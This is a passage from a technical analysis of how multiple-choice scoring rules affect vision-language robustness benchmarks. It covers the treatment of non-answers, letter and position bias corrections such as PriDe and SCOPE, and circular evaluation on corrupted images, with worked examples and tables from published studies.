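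The random rule also adds noise. With 200 draws, the number of correct guesses varies by about 6 between runs (one standard deviation), so the score moves by about 0.6 points even though the model's answers are the same.

### Why the rule matters more on damaged images

Now suppose the same model, on the clean versions of these images, gives 800 correct letters, 190 wrong ones and only 10 non-answers.

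| Rule for non-answers | Clean | Severely corrupted | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0 | 0.50 |
| Random letter | 80.3% | 45.0% | 35.3 | 0.56 |
| Left out | 80.8% | 50.0% | 30.8 | 0.62 |

The rules give accuracies that differ by less than a point on clean images but by 10 points on the corrupted ones. Nearly all of that 10-point difference therefore appears in the accuracy drop, which a robustness test is meant to measure. A test builder who compared the rules only on clean images would conclude that the choice hardly matters.

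If the corruption becomes even more severe, the model might give 250 correct letters, 250 wrong ones and 500 non-answers. Accuracy then falls from 40% to 25% if non-answers count as wrong, but stays at 50% if they are left out, which hides the effect of the extra corruption.

All this assumes that non-answers become more common as images get worse. That is plausible, since "I can't tell" is more often the honest reply to a blurred image, but it depends on the model and the prompt. An instruction to respond with only a letter, like the one in VLM-RobustBench, pushes models to guess and may keep non-answers rare however severe the corruption is.

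The refusal rates that Liu and colleagues give for MMBench don't show how refusals change as images become more damaged, because MMBench is a general benchmark. Across all of MMBench's repeated passes, GPT-4V refused in 1.8% of cases, Gemini Pro Vision in 1.6% and Qwen-VL-Max in 0.1%. Of the questions that GPT-4V rejected, 74% asked it to recognise celebrities, so most of its refusals reflected a policy rather than an unreadable image. Counting every rejected question as correct would have raised the models' scores by at most 2.4 points.

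A corruption test needs to report the share of non-answers for each model at each severity, so that readers can convert a score from one scoring rule to another. For example, if accuracy is 50% with non-answers excluded, and 20% of the replies were non-answers, then accuracy with non-answers counted as wrong is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

When the number of replies with no readable letter isn't reported, a score far below chance is one of the few visible warnings. In *SpatialViz-Bench*, a test of spatial imagination (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct scored 5% on a cube-counting task where random guessing would get 25%. Random guessing would almost never score that low. Either the model consistently favored wrong options, or many of its replies contained no letter that the scorer could read. The accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Above chance, the score doesn't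 even give a warning, because 40% looks the same whether the other 60% of replies are wrong letters or statements that the image is too blurry.

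## Why do models prefer some letters and positions, and does corruption strengthen the preference?

Suppose blur has completely hidden the bus number, and the options are A. 43, B. 48, C. 46 and D. 40. If a model answers A much more than a quarter of the time on questions like this, it may have a label preference, which is a tendency to choose the letter A whatever option it labels, or a position preference, which is a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. An ordinary list can't separate the two because A always comes first.

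### Telling letters from places

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 text-only language models. They first moved every correct answer to the same letter. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, llama-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. Moving the correct answers to A put llama-30B ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 67.2% with the original order and 65.3% with every correct answer at A.

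They measured the preference by calculating a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B and so on, then taking the standard deviation of these accuracies. This works better than counting how often a model picks each letter, because those counts also depend on how often each letter is correct.

Two experiments then separated the effect of letters from the effect of position. In the first, the researchers shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter appeared in every position, so a position preference could no longer favour one letter. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. In the second, they removed the letters and had the model write out the option it chose. This left only position preference, and the standard deviation fell to 1.0.

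Both results suggest that this model's preference was mainly for letters. Removing the letters also changes the task, because the model has to write out an answer instead of naming a label, but the shuffling experiment doesn't have that problem. The results for other models were less clear. Without letters, llama-30B and falcon-40B still had a pronounced position preference, and the imbalance on MMLU grew slightly in two Llama 2 models, perhaps because their letter and position preferences had partly cancelled out.

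The source of the letter preference is less clear. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of one family trained on the same data, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that some letters are correct more often in the training data. They suspect a mixture of training data, model size and training settings. For vision-language models, *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that most favour A and C and avoid the last option. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision chose A about 1.5 times as often as an unbiased model would, and E about 0.7 times as often. The paper attributes the low rate for E to how few training questions have an option E.

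### How PriDe removes the preference

Zheng and colleagues also built a correction, PriDe, which needs no correct answers and no retraining. It treats the probability a model gives to a letter as a product of two parts:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i)\;\propto\;P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\times P_{\text{debiased}}(o_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is a letter and $o_i$ is the option printed beside it. The prior is the probability the model would assign to the letter regardless of the option's content, and the debiased part is the probability it assigns to the option itself.

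To find the prior, PriDe rotates the options of a question until each of the $n$ options has stood beside each letter once. It then averages the logarithms of the observed probabilities for each letter:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i\mid I)\Big),$$

where $I$ runs over the rotations and softmax exponentiates the values and rescales them to add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since every letter has had every option beside it, the contribution of the options is the same for all letters, and only the prior makes them differ.

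PriDe does this for a small sample, for example 5% of the questions, and averages the results into one prior for the whole test. Each remaining question needs only one pass. PriDe then divides the probability of each letter by the prior for that letter and picks the largest result. With four options and a 5% sample, the test takes about 15% more passes than running each question once.

Suppose the prior is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each other letter, and on one question the model gives A 0.45, B 0.35, and C and D 0.10 each. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.125, 1.75, 0.5 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B.

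The prior also includes the position preference, because each letter always has the same position in an ordinary list. PriDe therefore removes the letter and position preferences together, without needing the size of each. But it assumes that the order of the options affects neither the prior nor the probability the model would give each answer without that prior, and that one prior fits all the questions.

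That last assumption is doubtful in a corruption test. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again when the test material changes predictably, as it does between sharp and heavily blurred images, so a careful tester would make a new estimate at each severity. The correction would probably also change more answers on damaged images, because PriDe mostly altered answers the model had given with low confidence.

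### Questions with nothing in them

A more direct way to find a preference is to take away everything else. In Jeong, Kim and Whangbo's *SCOPE* (2025), a model receives 1,000 prompts that ask it to choose among randomly generated strings of letters, without any real question. The share of choices that falls on each place, $p_i$, estimates its preference. SCOPE then arranges the real test so that the key goes to place $i$ with a probability $q_i$ proportional to $1/p_i$, and gives all options the same label. If the model chose by preference alone, its chance of hitting the key would be

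$$\ell=\sum_i p_i q_i=\frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}.$$

The motivation was an experiment in which Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.0% on a sample of MMLU, but 53.3% when the correct answers were placed only in positions it rarely chose.

Spreading the keys evenly is enough to make the test neutral, because a model that guesses by preference is then right with probability $\sum_i p_i/n=1/n$, whatever its preference. SCOPE goes further and lowers that probability. For a model that picks the first place 40% of the time and the others 20% each, the probability under SCOPE, $\ell$, is 22.9% instead of 25%. The stronger the preference, the lower the score from guessing, so different models would have different floors on unreadable images. Jeong and colleagues report an $\ell$ of 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four-option questions. A value that low is possible only if the model almost never chose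 at least one of the places, and SCOPE would then put most of the keys in places the model rarely picks.

The prompt itself can also create a preference for a letter. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) uses 1,000 questions made of random words, so an unbiased model should score about 25%. It puts five solved examples before each question and moves the answer marked correct to the same letter in all six. Some models then scored above 95% by copying the letter from the examples. When dashes replaced the letters and the models were asked for the full text of the answer, several fell close to 25%, though others stayed near 50%.

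Neither of these studies used images. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) applies the idea to models that answer questions about videos, and finds that preferences show most clearly when the content is empty. Video-LLaVA rarely chose the later options. But SeViLA spread its choices almost evenly over five options on one dataset, so empty content doesn't always produce a strong preference.

### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

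*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the key-moving test on newer models of very different sizes, using MMLU, whose questions have no images. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst accuracy across key positions A to D.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
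| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that increasing model size greatly reduces the preference. The first column supports this only loosely, since Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. Reasoning has a clearer effect. Asking models to think step by step narrowed the gap for every model in the table except GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no preference in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

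Corruption tests often don't let the model reason before it answers. VLM-RobustBench, for example, asks for only a letter, which is closer to the first column. Even if reasoning were allowed, its benefit probably wouldn't survive heavy blur. On an exam question, a model can work out something it didn't see at once, which makes its preference for a letter or position less likely to decide the answer. But reasoning can't recover a digit that the blur has removed.

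A small preference under good conditions doesn't guarantee a small one under other conditions. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese.

### Forty-eight ways to print the same options

Even the punctuation around a label can change the score. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven vision-language models on five datasets. They combined four kinds of label (capital letters, lowercase letters, numbers and Roman numerals) with four ways of punctuating them and three ways of separating the options, which gave 48 formats with the same meaning. They also rotated the options so that a preference for certain positions could not explain the differences in score.

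The next table gives each of five models' lowest and highest accuracy across formats on A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs. The last column gives the share of outputs that were valid labels in that model's lowest-accuracy format.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Valid labels at the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV | 3.8% | 91.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.8% | 86.8% | 44.1% |
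| Phi-4 | 68.3% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.1% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Gemma-3 | 77.1% | 78.7% | 100% |

Most of LLaVA-OV's 87-point range comes from its failure to produce valid labels (last column), rather than from a collapse in understanding. Rosenthal and colleagues accepted only an exact match, so "A." counted as wrong when the key was "A". In its worst format, LLaVA-OV produced a valid label only 4.4% of the time, and most of those labels were correct. Rosenthal and colleagues say that failures to follow the instruction play only a minor role overall, which may be true of the average over all formats but not of the most extreme scores.

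The cause is partly the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the tokens a model reads. When a label is printed as "(A)", some tokenizers merge the opening bracket and the letter into one token, "(A". The plain token "A" then never appears in the list of options, although the model has to write it as its answer. In formats where this happened, accuracy was on average 43 points lower for LLaVA-1.5 and 31 points lower for LLaVA-OV. The merging didn't lower the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL or Phi-4, and Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate. The models could write only as many tokens as a label needs, so some may have copied the merged token and failed the exact match.

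A result on A-OKVQA supports this reading. LLaVA-OV's written answers scored 42.4% in the benchmark's standard format, which labels the options with lowercase letters in double brackets. The same model scored 91.4% when the researchers applied PriDe, which compares the probabilities of the labels and so always selects one, so it evidently had the information to answer most of the questions.

Accuracy can vary with the kind of label even when the output is readable. With Roman numerals, dots and line breaks, LLaVA-OV gave a valid label 99.4% of the time but scored only 59.9%, about 31 points less than with capital letters in the same layout. Rosenthal and colleagues report that this model strongly favoured certain Roman numerals. They also examined the parts of the models that copy a label from the list into the answer, and found that accuracy was higher where these parts concentrated more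 sharply on a single label. The correlation across kinds of label was 0.93 on each of two datasets, but each dataset had only four or five kinds.

More recent models vary less across formats. On V*Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% over the 48 formats. The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 kinds of prompt on ten models and found that accuracy deviated by up to 15%. A corruption test can avoid much of this variation by using one format throughout, but that does not show whether the format gets harder to handle as the image gets worse. Rosenthal and colleagues used undamaged images, so their results do not show this either.

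### A small model of blur and preference

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how corruption and a label preference could interact. Let the image add a score of $e$ to the key and nothing to the distractors, and let label A have a fixed bonus of 1, whatever stands beside it. The probability of choosing option $k$ with total score $s_k$ is then

$$P(k)=\frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\exp(s_j)}.$$

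A sharp image has a high $e$, and an image without usable information has $e=0$. The last column assumes that the keys are spread evenly over the letters.

| $e$ | Accuracy, key is A | Accuracy, key elsewhere | Average, keys spread evenly | Average, 40% of keys on A | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 81% | 84.4% | 86.5% | 32% |
| 2 | 87% | 61% | 67.5% | 71.4% | 39% |
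| 1 | 71% | 37% | 45.2% | 50.4% | 45% |
| 0 | 48% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 48% |

The bonus is 1 in every row, yet the share of A answers grows from 32% to 48%. Corruption can therefore strengthen the preference's effect without changing the preference, by reducing the evidence the image provides against it. This is PriDe's product of prior and belief in another form, and the bottom row shows the prior alone.

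With the keys spread evenly, average accuracy at $e=0$ is exactly 25%, the same as for a model that guesses at random. The model's losses on the other questions cancel its gains on questions with the key at A. A researcher who looks only at the average would not notice that nearly half the model's answers are A.

If A is the correct answer to 40% of the questions, the same model scores 29.5% on images that give it no useful information. Such a test is quite possible, because *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) finds that models distribute the correct answers unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions, including questions about images. The paper also finds that most of them tend to put the correct answer at A in mathematics questions. Test builders who have a model write their questions need to shuffle the options afterwards.

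The preference also makes a model look slightly more robust, because it lowers accuracy when the image is usable but not when the image is too corrupted to help. Without the bonus, accuracy would fall from 87.0% at $e=3$ to 25%, a drop of 62.0 points. With the bonus, the drop is 59.4 points if the keys are evenly spread and 57.0 if 40% of them are on A. Relative robustness rises from 0.29 to 0.30 and 0.34, respectively.

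The decline is smooth only if we treat the probabilities as how often the model gives each letter. A model that always gave its most probable letter would answer every question correctly while $e$ was above 1, and would answer A to every question once $e$ fell below 1. Real questions lose different amounts of evidence under the same blur, so the change over a whole benchmark would be more gradual.

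### Evidence from hard questions and blurred images

Under the model, preferences should matter more when the image provides less information about the answer. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested something close to this on undamaged pictures of birds, dogs, cars and other subjects. They made the questions harder by choosing distractors more similar to the key, and kept the keys evenly spread. They also ran each question with the labels in the order A, B, C, D and again in the order D, C, B, A. With the labels reversed, a model that prefers the letter A should favor the last option, while one that prefers the first position should still favor the first.

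On easy bird questions, the models chose the four letters about equally often. On hard ones, LLaVA-1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as it should have in both orders, which shows a preference for the letter rather than its position. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed a mixture of letter and position preferences, and InternVL2.5-8B had only a moderate preference for A. LLaVA's accuracy on these hard questions was 37.5%, not far above chance, so the preference appeared where the model had little other basis for choosing. *CARTE* (2026), a text-only test of knowledge about France, similarly found the largest imbalance in models that scored at chance and in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The letter chosen most often differed among those models, so a preference measured on one model can't be used to correct another.

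Hard distractors differ from blur, and the closest experiment with damaged images tests a different preference, for longer options. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) wrote versions of each question in which the correct answer was either the only long option or the only short one, then applied one strong level of Gaussian blur to the images. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on bird questions.

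| Options | Image | Key is the short one | Key is the long one | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without species names | Sharp | 26.6% | 93.4% | 66.8 |
| Without species names | Blurred | 11.7% | 83.7% | 72.0 |
| With species names | Sharp | 50.7% | 93.9% | 43.2 |
| With species names | Blurred | 16.0% | 85.7% | 69.7 |

Blur widened the gap in both versions, and much more when the options named the species. On sharp images, the names had reduced the model's preference for long options, and blur removed most of that effect. When the correct option was short, accuracy on blurred images fell well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model usually chose a long distractor. Blur could strengthen a preference for certain letters in the same way, but the experiment didn't test that, and it used only one level of blur.

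*DistortBench* (2026) reports how often models chose each answer letter when asked to identify the distortion in an image. Most models spread their choices fairly evenly, but Qwen2-VL 7B strongly favoured C and D. The counts combine all the images, so they can't show whether the imbalance grew with severity. Stronger distortion might also make the question easier to answer, because the question is about the distortion itself.

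No published study seems to report how often models choose each letter at each corruption severity. Researchers who have saved the answers from an existing corruption test could find out without rerunning a model. They would count the letters chosen at each severity and compare accuracy between questions whose correct answer is A, B, C or D. If the preference increasingly determines the answers as the image gets worse, the four accuracies should move apart, even while their average falls toward 25%, as it would if the model guessed evenly.

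## What does circular evaluation correct, and what does it do to robustness scores?

A model that answers A to every unreadable question gets a quarter of them right if the correct answers are evenly spread over four letters. Circular evaluation removes these points by repeating each question with the options in a different order. Liu and colleagues introduced the method as CircularEval in MMBench.

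A question with four options takes up to four passes. After each pass, the tester moves the first option to the end of the list and leaves the letters where they are. For the bus with the number 48, the passes look like this:

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 43 | 46 | 40 | A |
| 2 | 43 | 46 | 40 | 48 | D |
| 3 | 46 | 40 | 48 | 43 | C |
| 4 | 40 | 48 | 43 | 46 | B |

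The model gets the point only if it chooses 48 in all four passes. With $Q$ questions and $N_q$ options for question $q$, the score is

$$A_{\text{circ}}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\;\prod_{r=1}^{N_q}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_{q,r}=y_{q,r}\big],$$

where $\hat y_{q,r}$ is the letter the model chose in pass $r$ and $y_{q,r}$ is the correct one. A single wrong pass makes the product zero.

Circular evaluation marks a question correct only if the model is right in every pass, so the tester can stop after the first mistake. If the correct answer is at A in pass 1, a model that always answers A is right in pass 1 and wrong in pass 2, and passes 3 and 4 can't change the result. If a model has the same independent chance $p$ of being right in each pass, a four-option question takes $1+p+p^2+p^3$ passes on average. That is about 3.4 passes at 90% accuracy and 1.3 at 25%, so a corruption test needs fewer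 passes as the images get worse. However, stopping early leaves the tester with less data on which letters the model prefers.

### What happened to the MMBench scores

Liu and colleagues scored 21 models on the public part of MMBench, using both single-pass and circular evaluation. The results are dated now, but they show how much the scoring rule can matter. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% in a single pass to 2.6% under circular evaluation. GPT-4V dropped 10.8 points to 74.3%. The gap between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, which differ in the size of their language model, grew from 2.1 to 4.7 points.

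Circular evaluation also changed the ranking of some models. InternLM-XComposer2, an open model, was 1.3 points behind GPT-4V in a single pass and 4.8 points ahead under circular evaluation. Qwen-VL-Plus and LLaVA-InternLM2-20B scored almost the same in a single pass, at 79.5% and 79.8%, but 62.9% and 72.8% under circular evaluation.

The wider gaps between models' scores are not necessarily more accurate, although Liu and colleagues count them as an advantage because they make models easier to tell apart. Squaring every score would also move 80% and 90% further apart without adding any information. The changes in rank are more informative, because they mean that some models were less consistent than others with the same single-pass score. Option letters and positions may not fully explain these changes, though. Qwen-VL-Plus often ignored the answer format, and under circular evaluation,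 a failed answer extraction in any pass means the whole question is counted as wrong.

### Three ways to guess

When the image shows nothing useful and the question has four options, a model's score under circular evaluation depends on how it guesses.

A model that picks one of the four options at random in each pass, independently of the other passes, is right all four times with probability $(1/4)^4=1/256$, or 0.39%. A model that always picks the same letter scores exactly 0%, because the correct option has that letter in only one of the four passes. Rotation has no effect on a model that always picks the same option text, for example the largest number. That model is right in all four passes whenever the largest number is correct. If the largest number is correct in a quarter of the questions, the model scores 25%, the same as in a single pass.

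*MangaUB* (Ikuta, Wöhler and Aizawa, 2024) has real examples of the last two. In one test, models saw three panels of a manga, or Japanese comic, and had to choose which of three others came next. The options were "Bottom left", "Bottom middle" and "Bottom right". LLaVA-1.5 chose "Bottom middle" every time, whatever order the options were in, and scored 33.3%, the best result in the main version of the task. CogVLM chose B every time and scored 0%. GPT-4o scored 2.5%.

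OpenFlamingo v2 may be a milder case. Its circular score was 2.6% on the English questions but 14.3% on a Chinese translation of them. It may have repeated the same option text more often in Chinese, which would raise its score without any use of the image. Better understanding of the Chinese version is an unlikely explanation.

Circular evaluation therefore corrects for preferences for particular letters and positions, but not for preferences based on the text of the options. A model that favours the longest option, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did on blurred bird photographs, can pass every rotation when that option is correct. This makes the floor of a corruption test uncertain. Two models that get no information from blurred images can score 0% and 25%, and the second will look more robust because of a preference unrelated to vision.

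### GPT-4 without the images

Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the MMBench questions as text only, and it scored 2.9%, which they describe as random-level accuracy. Independent guessing gets only 0.39% of four-option questions right in every pass, but MMBench also has questions with three options, where the rate is 3.7%, and two options, where it is 25%. If one question in ten had two options and the rest had four, random guessing would score about 2.9%.

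The figure is also low partly because of how the questions were selected. Liu and colleagues used three language models, including GPT-4, to find and remove questions that didn't need the image, and they ran that check with circular evaluation too. Questions that GPT-4 could consistently answer from the text were therefore more likely to be removed. The check probably also removed some questions on which the option text GPT-4 tends to choose happened to be correct. A model that tends to choose different options might score higher on the same questions without the images.

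Non-answers may also have contributed. A language model asked about a missing picture may reasonably reply that it can't see one, and MMBench counts that reply as wrong. Liu and colleagues give refusal rates for three commercial vision-language models but not for text-only GPT-4, so we don't know how the remaining 97.1% divides between wrong letters and refusals. GPT-4 scored 0.6% on questions about the general look of an image, such as its style or setting, and 7.4% on questions about relations between people or things. Frequent refusals on the first kind could produce that pattern, but so could differences in the number of options or in how easily the answer can be guessed from the wording.

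Non-answers generally lower scores more under circular evaluation. If 5% of replies are non-answers and they occur independently, 18.5% of four-option questions have at least one across their four passes. Gemini Pro Vision's results hint at this effect. The model refused in 1.6% of all passes. If it had refused the same questions in every pass, counting refusals as correct should have added no more than about 1.6 points, but it added 2.4, so some questions were probably lost because of a refusal in only one or two passes. The loss could be much larger on damaged images if non-answers are more common there.

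### How a 20-point drop becomes 42 points

Suppose corruption lowers a model's single-pass accuracy from 90% to 70%. If the model has the same chance of success on every four-option question, and each pass is independent of the others, its circular scores are

$$0.9^4\approx 0.66,\qquad 0.7^4\approx 0.24.$$

The accuracy drop grows from 20 points to 42. Relative robustness falls from 0.78 to 0.37, because the ratio is also raised to the fourth power.

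At lower accuracies, circular evaluation shrinks the drop instead of enlarging it. A fall from 50% to 30% in a single pass becomes a fall from 6.3% to 0.8%, or 5.4 points. The turning point is at about 63%, where the slope of $a^4$ is 1. As severity increases, circular accuracy would therefore fall steeply at first and then flatten out near zero, even if single-pass accuracy fell in a straight line.

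The score under circular evaluation also depends on the number of options. A model with 90% accuracy per pass would get 48% with seven options and 35% with ten, as in MMMU-Pro. Score drops therefore aren't comparable between corruption tests that use circular evaluation with different numbers of options.

### Are the passes independent?

On MMBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 73.7% in a single pass. If its passes were independent and all questions equally hard, its circular score would be $0.737^4$, or 29.5%, but it was 62.5%. Questions with fewer than four options can't explain the difference, because the predicted score would be only 54.3% even if every question had two options.

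LLaVA answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in every order. If the single-pass run used one of these orders, all of its errors were among the 37.5% of questions that LLaVA failed under circular evaluation. Those questions also contributed the other 11.2 points of LLaVA's single-pass score, so it got about 30% of them right in that run, not much better than guessing among four options.

This suggests a different model of what happens. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and gets them right in any order, and guesses at random on the rest. With four options,

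$$A_{\text{single}}=k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad A_{\text{circ}}=k+\frac{1-k}{256}.$$

The first equation gives $k$ from the single-pass score, and the second uses $k$ to predict the circular score. The table compares this prediction, and the one that assumes independent passes, with the scores Liu and colleagues measured.

| Model | Single pass | Predicted, independent passes | Predicted, known or guessed | Measured circular score |
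|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 49.3% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4V | 85.1% | 52.4% | 80.2% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 65.1% | 62.5% |
| VisualGLM | 63.1% | 15.9% | 51.0% | 36.1% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 1.8% | 15.9% | 2.6% |

Both predictions are approximate because they treat every question as having four options. The "known or guessed" prediction is within three points of the measured score for InternLM-XComposer2 and both LLaVA models. It is about six points too high for GPT-4V, partly, perhaps, because GPT-4V refused some questions. VisualGLM's score is almost midway between the two predictions, so it could often find the right answer in one order but not in another. OpenFlamingo v2's score is close to the prediction for independent passes, but it would also be near zero if the model chose the same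 letter in every order on most questions.

For a corruption test, it matters which description fits, because the same 20-point loss leads to very different circular scores.

| Scoring and type of error | Clean | Corrupted | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 90% | 70% | 20 | 0.78 |
| Circular, answers known or guessed | 87% | 60% | 27 | 0.69 |
| Circular, passes independent | 66% | 24% | 42 | 0.37 |

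If corruption turns known answers into guesses, circular evaluation increases the drop by about a third. This increase is arguably a correction, because the share of known answers fell by 27 points and lucky guesses offset a quarter of that loss in the single-pass score. If corruption instead makes the model slightly less reliable on every question, the drop doubles, and most of the extra loss comes from questions that the model still answers correctly in most option orders. LLaVA's scores on clean images fit the first description better, but we can't tell from them which of the two effects blur would have.

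### What rotation does to the blurred bus

Circular evaluation is harsh on the reader who can make out only two digits and a leading 4. With the options 48, 43, 152 and 6, this reader scores 50% in a single pass. If the reader chooses afresh between 48 and 43 in each of the four passes, the chance of being right every time is $(1/2)^4$, or 6.3%. If $m$ of the four options fit, the same guessing gives an accuracy of $1/m$ in a single pass and $1/m^4$ under circular evaluation.

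This reader has correctly ruled out two options, yet its circular score is now close to that of a reader who sees nothing. With 48, 43, 46 and 40, the score falls to 0.39%, well below the 10% that the same reader gets on the open question. Circular evaluation therefore doesn't turn a multiple-choice score into an estimate of the open-ended score, since the result can be lower than the open-ended score.

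The score can also be higher. With the options 48, 17, 152 and 6, the reader still scores 100%, because rotating the options doesn't make weak distractors any harder to rule out.

### Averages, votes and all 24 orders

A tester who has run all the rotations can also average the accuracy over the passes, so that a question answered correctly in three of four orders counts as 0.75. Another method is a majority vote, in which the model's answer is the option it chose most often and a tie counts as wrong. Ikuta and colleagues use this for questions with more than four options, because they found circular evaluation too strict there. A stricter method is to require a correct answer in every possible order, which for four options means 24 orders instead of the four that rotation uses.

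The table gives the expected score on four-option questions about images that show nothing useful.

| How the model guesses | Average over rotations | Majority vote | Circular | All 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random in each pass | 25% | 19.1% | 0.39% | practically 0% |
| Always the same letter | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the same option text | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Four random guesses can turn out in 256 ways. In one of them the correct option gets all four votes, in 12 it gets three, and in 36 it gets two while the other two votes go to different options. The correct option therefore wins in 49 of the 256 cases, or 19.1%. A model that always chooses the same letter gives each option one vote, which is a tie.

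The average has a known floor of 25%, which doesn't depend on how the model guesses or how often the test's author made A the correct answer. But the average still includes points from lucky guesses, and it can't distinguish a model that answers half the questions reliably from one that answers all of them unreliably. Circular evaluation can distinguish them, but its floor depends on how the model guesses.

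The vote is a compromise, and a model's score can differ greatly between the two rules. In another MangaUB task, models had to pick which of six panels showed a given setting, time of day or type of weather. GPT-4o scored 2.8% under circular evaluation and 50.8% by vote, so it often preferred the right panel but almost never chose it in all six orders. The choice of rule can also change rankings. When models had to name a character's emotion from seven options, LLaVA-NeXT was ahead of LLaVA-1.5 under circular evaluation (41.4% to 39.3%) but behind it by vote (49.4% to 51.2%).

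Testing every order of the answer options can show why a score is low. Ikuta and colleagues did this for the three-option question about the next panel. GPT-4o was right 90.6% of the time with the options in the order left, middle, right, but 7.0% of the time with middle, right, left. The second order is a rotation of the first, so the same questions appear in both, and at most 7.0% of them could pass circular evaluation. A reader who saw only GPT-4o's circular score of 2.5% might conclude that it couldn't follow the story at all.

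Rotation also keeps the options in the same cyclic order, which a full set of orders would vary. In the bus table, 43 always comes directly after 48, except when 48 is last and 43 is first. A preference that depends on which options are next to each other could therefore persist through all four passes. Testing every order quickly becomes impractical, since six options have 720 orders. Reordering also can't correct preferences about the format of the labels. Rosenthal and colleagues found that circular evaluation worked well against order preferences, but their rankings still changed with the format.

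### Which corruption tests rotate the options

At least one corruption benchmark uses circular evaluation. *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MMD-Bench, which applies 16 types of corruption at three severities to six existing benchmarks. MMD-Bench keeps each benchmark's original scoring rule, so the MMBench part uses circular evaluation. The paper's own model, CLEAR-RL, can generate a cleaner internal version of a damaged image before it answers. It scored 80.0% on clean MMBench images, then 79.4%, 78.5% and 72.5% as severity increased.

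That is a drop of 7.5 points from clean images to the highest severity. Hao and colleagues don't report a single-pass score alongside it, but we can estimate one from the two models above. For questions with four options, the single-pass drop would be about 5.7 points if answers are either known or guessed, and about 2.3 if the passes are independent. Comparing the 7.5 points with a drop from a single-pass benchmark could easily make CLEAR-RL seem more fragile than it is.

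The problem also affects the overall result. Hao and colleagues report an average drop of 5.3 points for CLEAR-RL across the six benchmarks. The average combines the circular score from MMBench, ordinary accuracy from four other benchmarks, and GPT-4's grades for open-ended answers on MM-Vet. Changing only the scoring rule for MMBench would change the average, even if the model's answers in each pass stayed the same.

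VLM-RobustBench scores each reply separately, and Saxena and colleagues describe no rule for combining replies to the same question asked with its options in different orders. They draw their MMBench sample from a public set of 4,329 items, but Liu and colleagues count only 3,217 questions in the whole benchmark. The larger number probably includes copies of the same questions with the options rotated, each treated as a separate item. If so, the published accuracy is roughly an average over option orders. That would already limit the effect of a model's preference for certain letters, but the score would still include points for lucky guesses.

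The extra computation is an obvious reason not to rotate the answer options. Saxena and colleagues ran each model under 135 conditions and used only a fifth of the MMBench items to keep this manageable. Four passes per question could have required up to four times as many replies.

Their data also show how the two rules could give different results on corrupted images. At the highest severity, an average of 6.3% of MMBench answers changed from right to wrong, and 1.8% changed from wrong to right. These changes partly cancel out in a single pass. Under circular evaluation, one change from right to wrong loses the question, while a change from wrong to right helps only if the model is also right in every other order, so lucky gains would mostly disappear and losses could add up over the passes.

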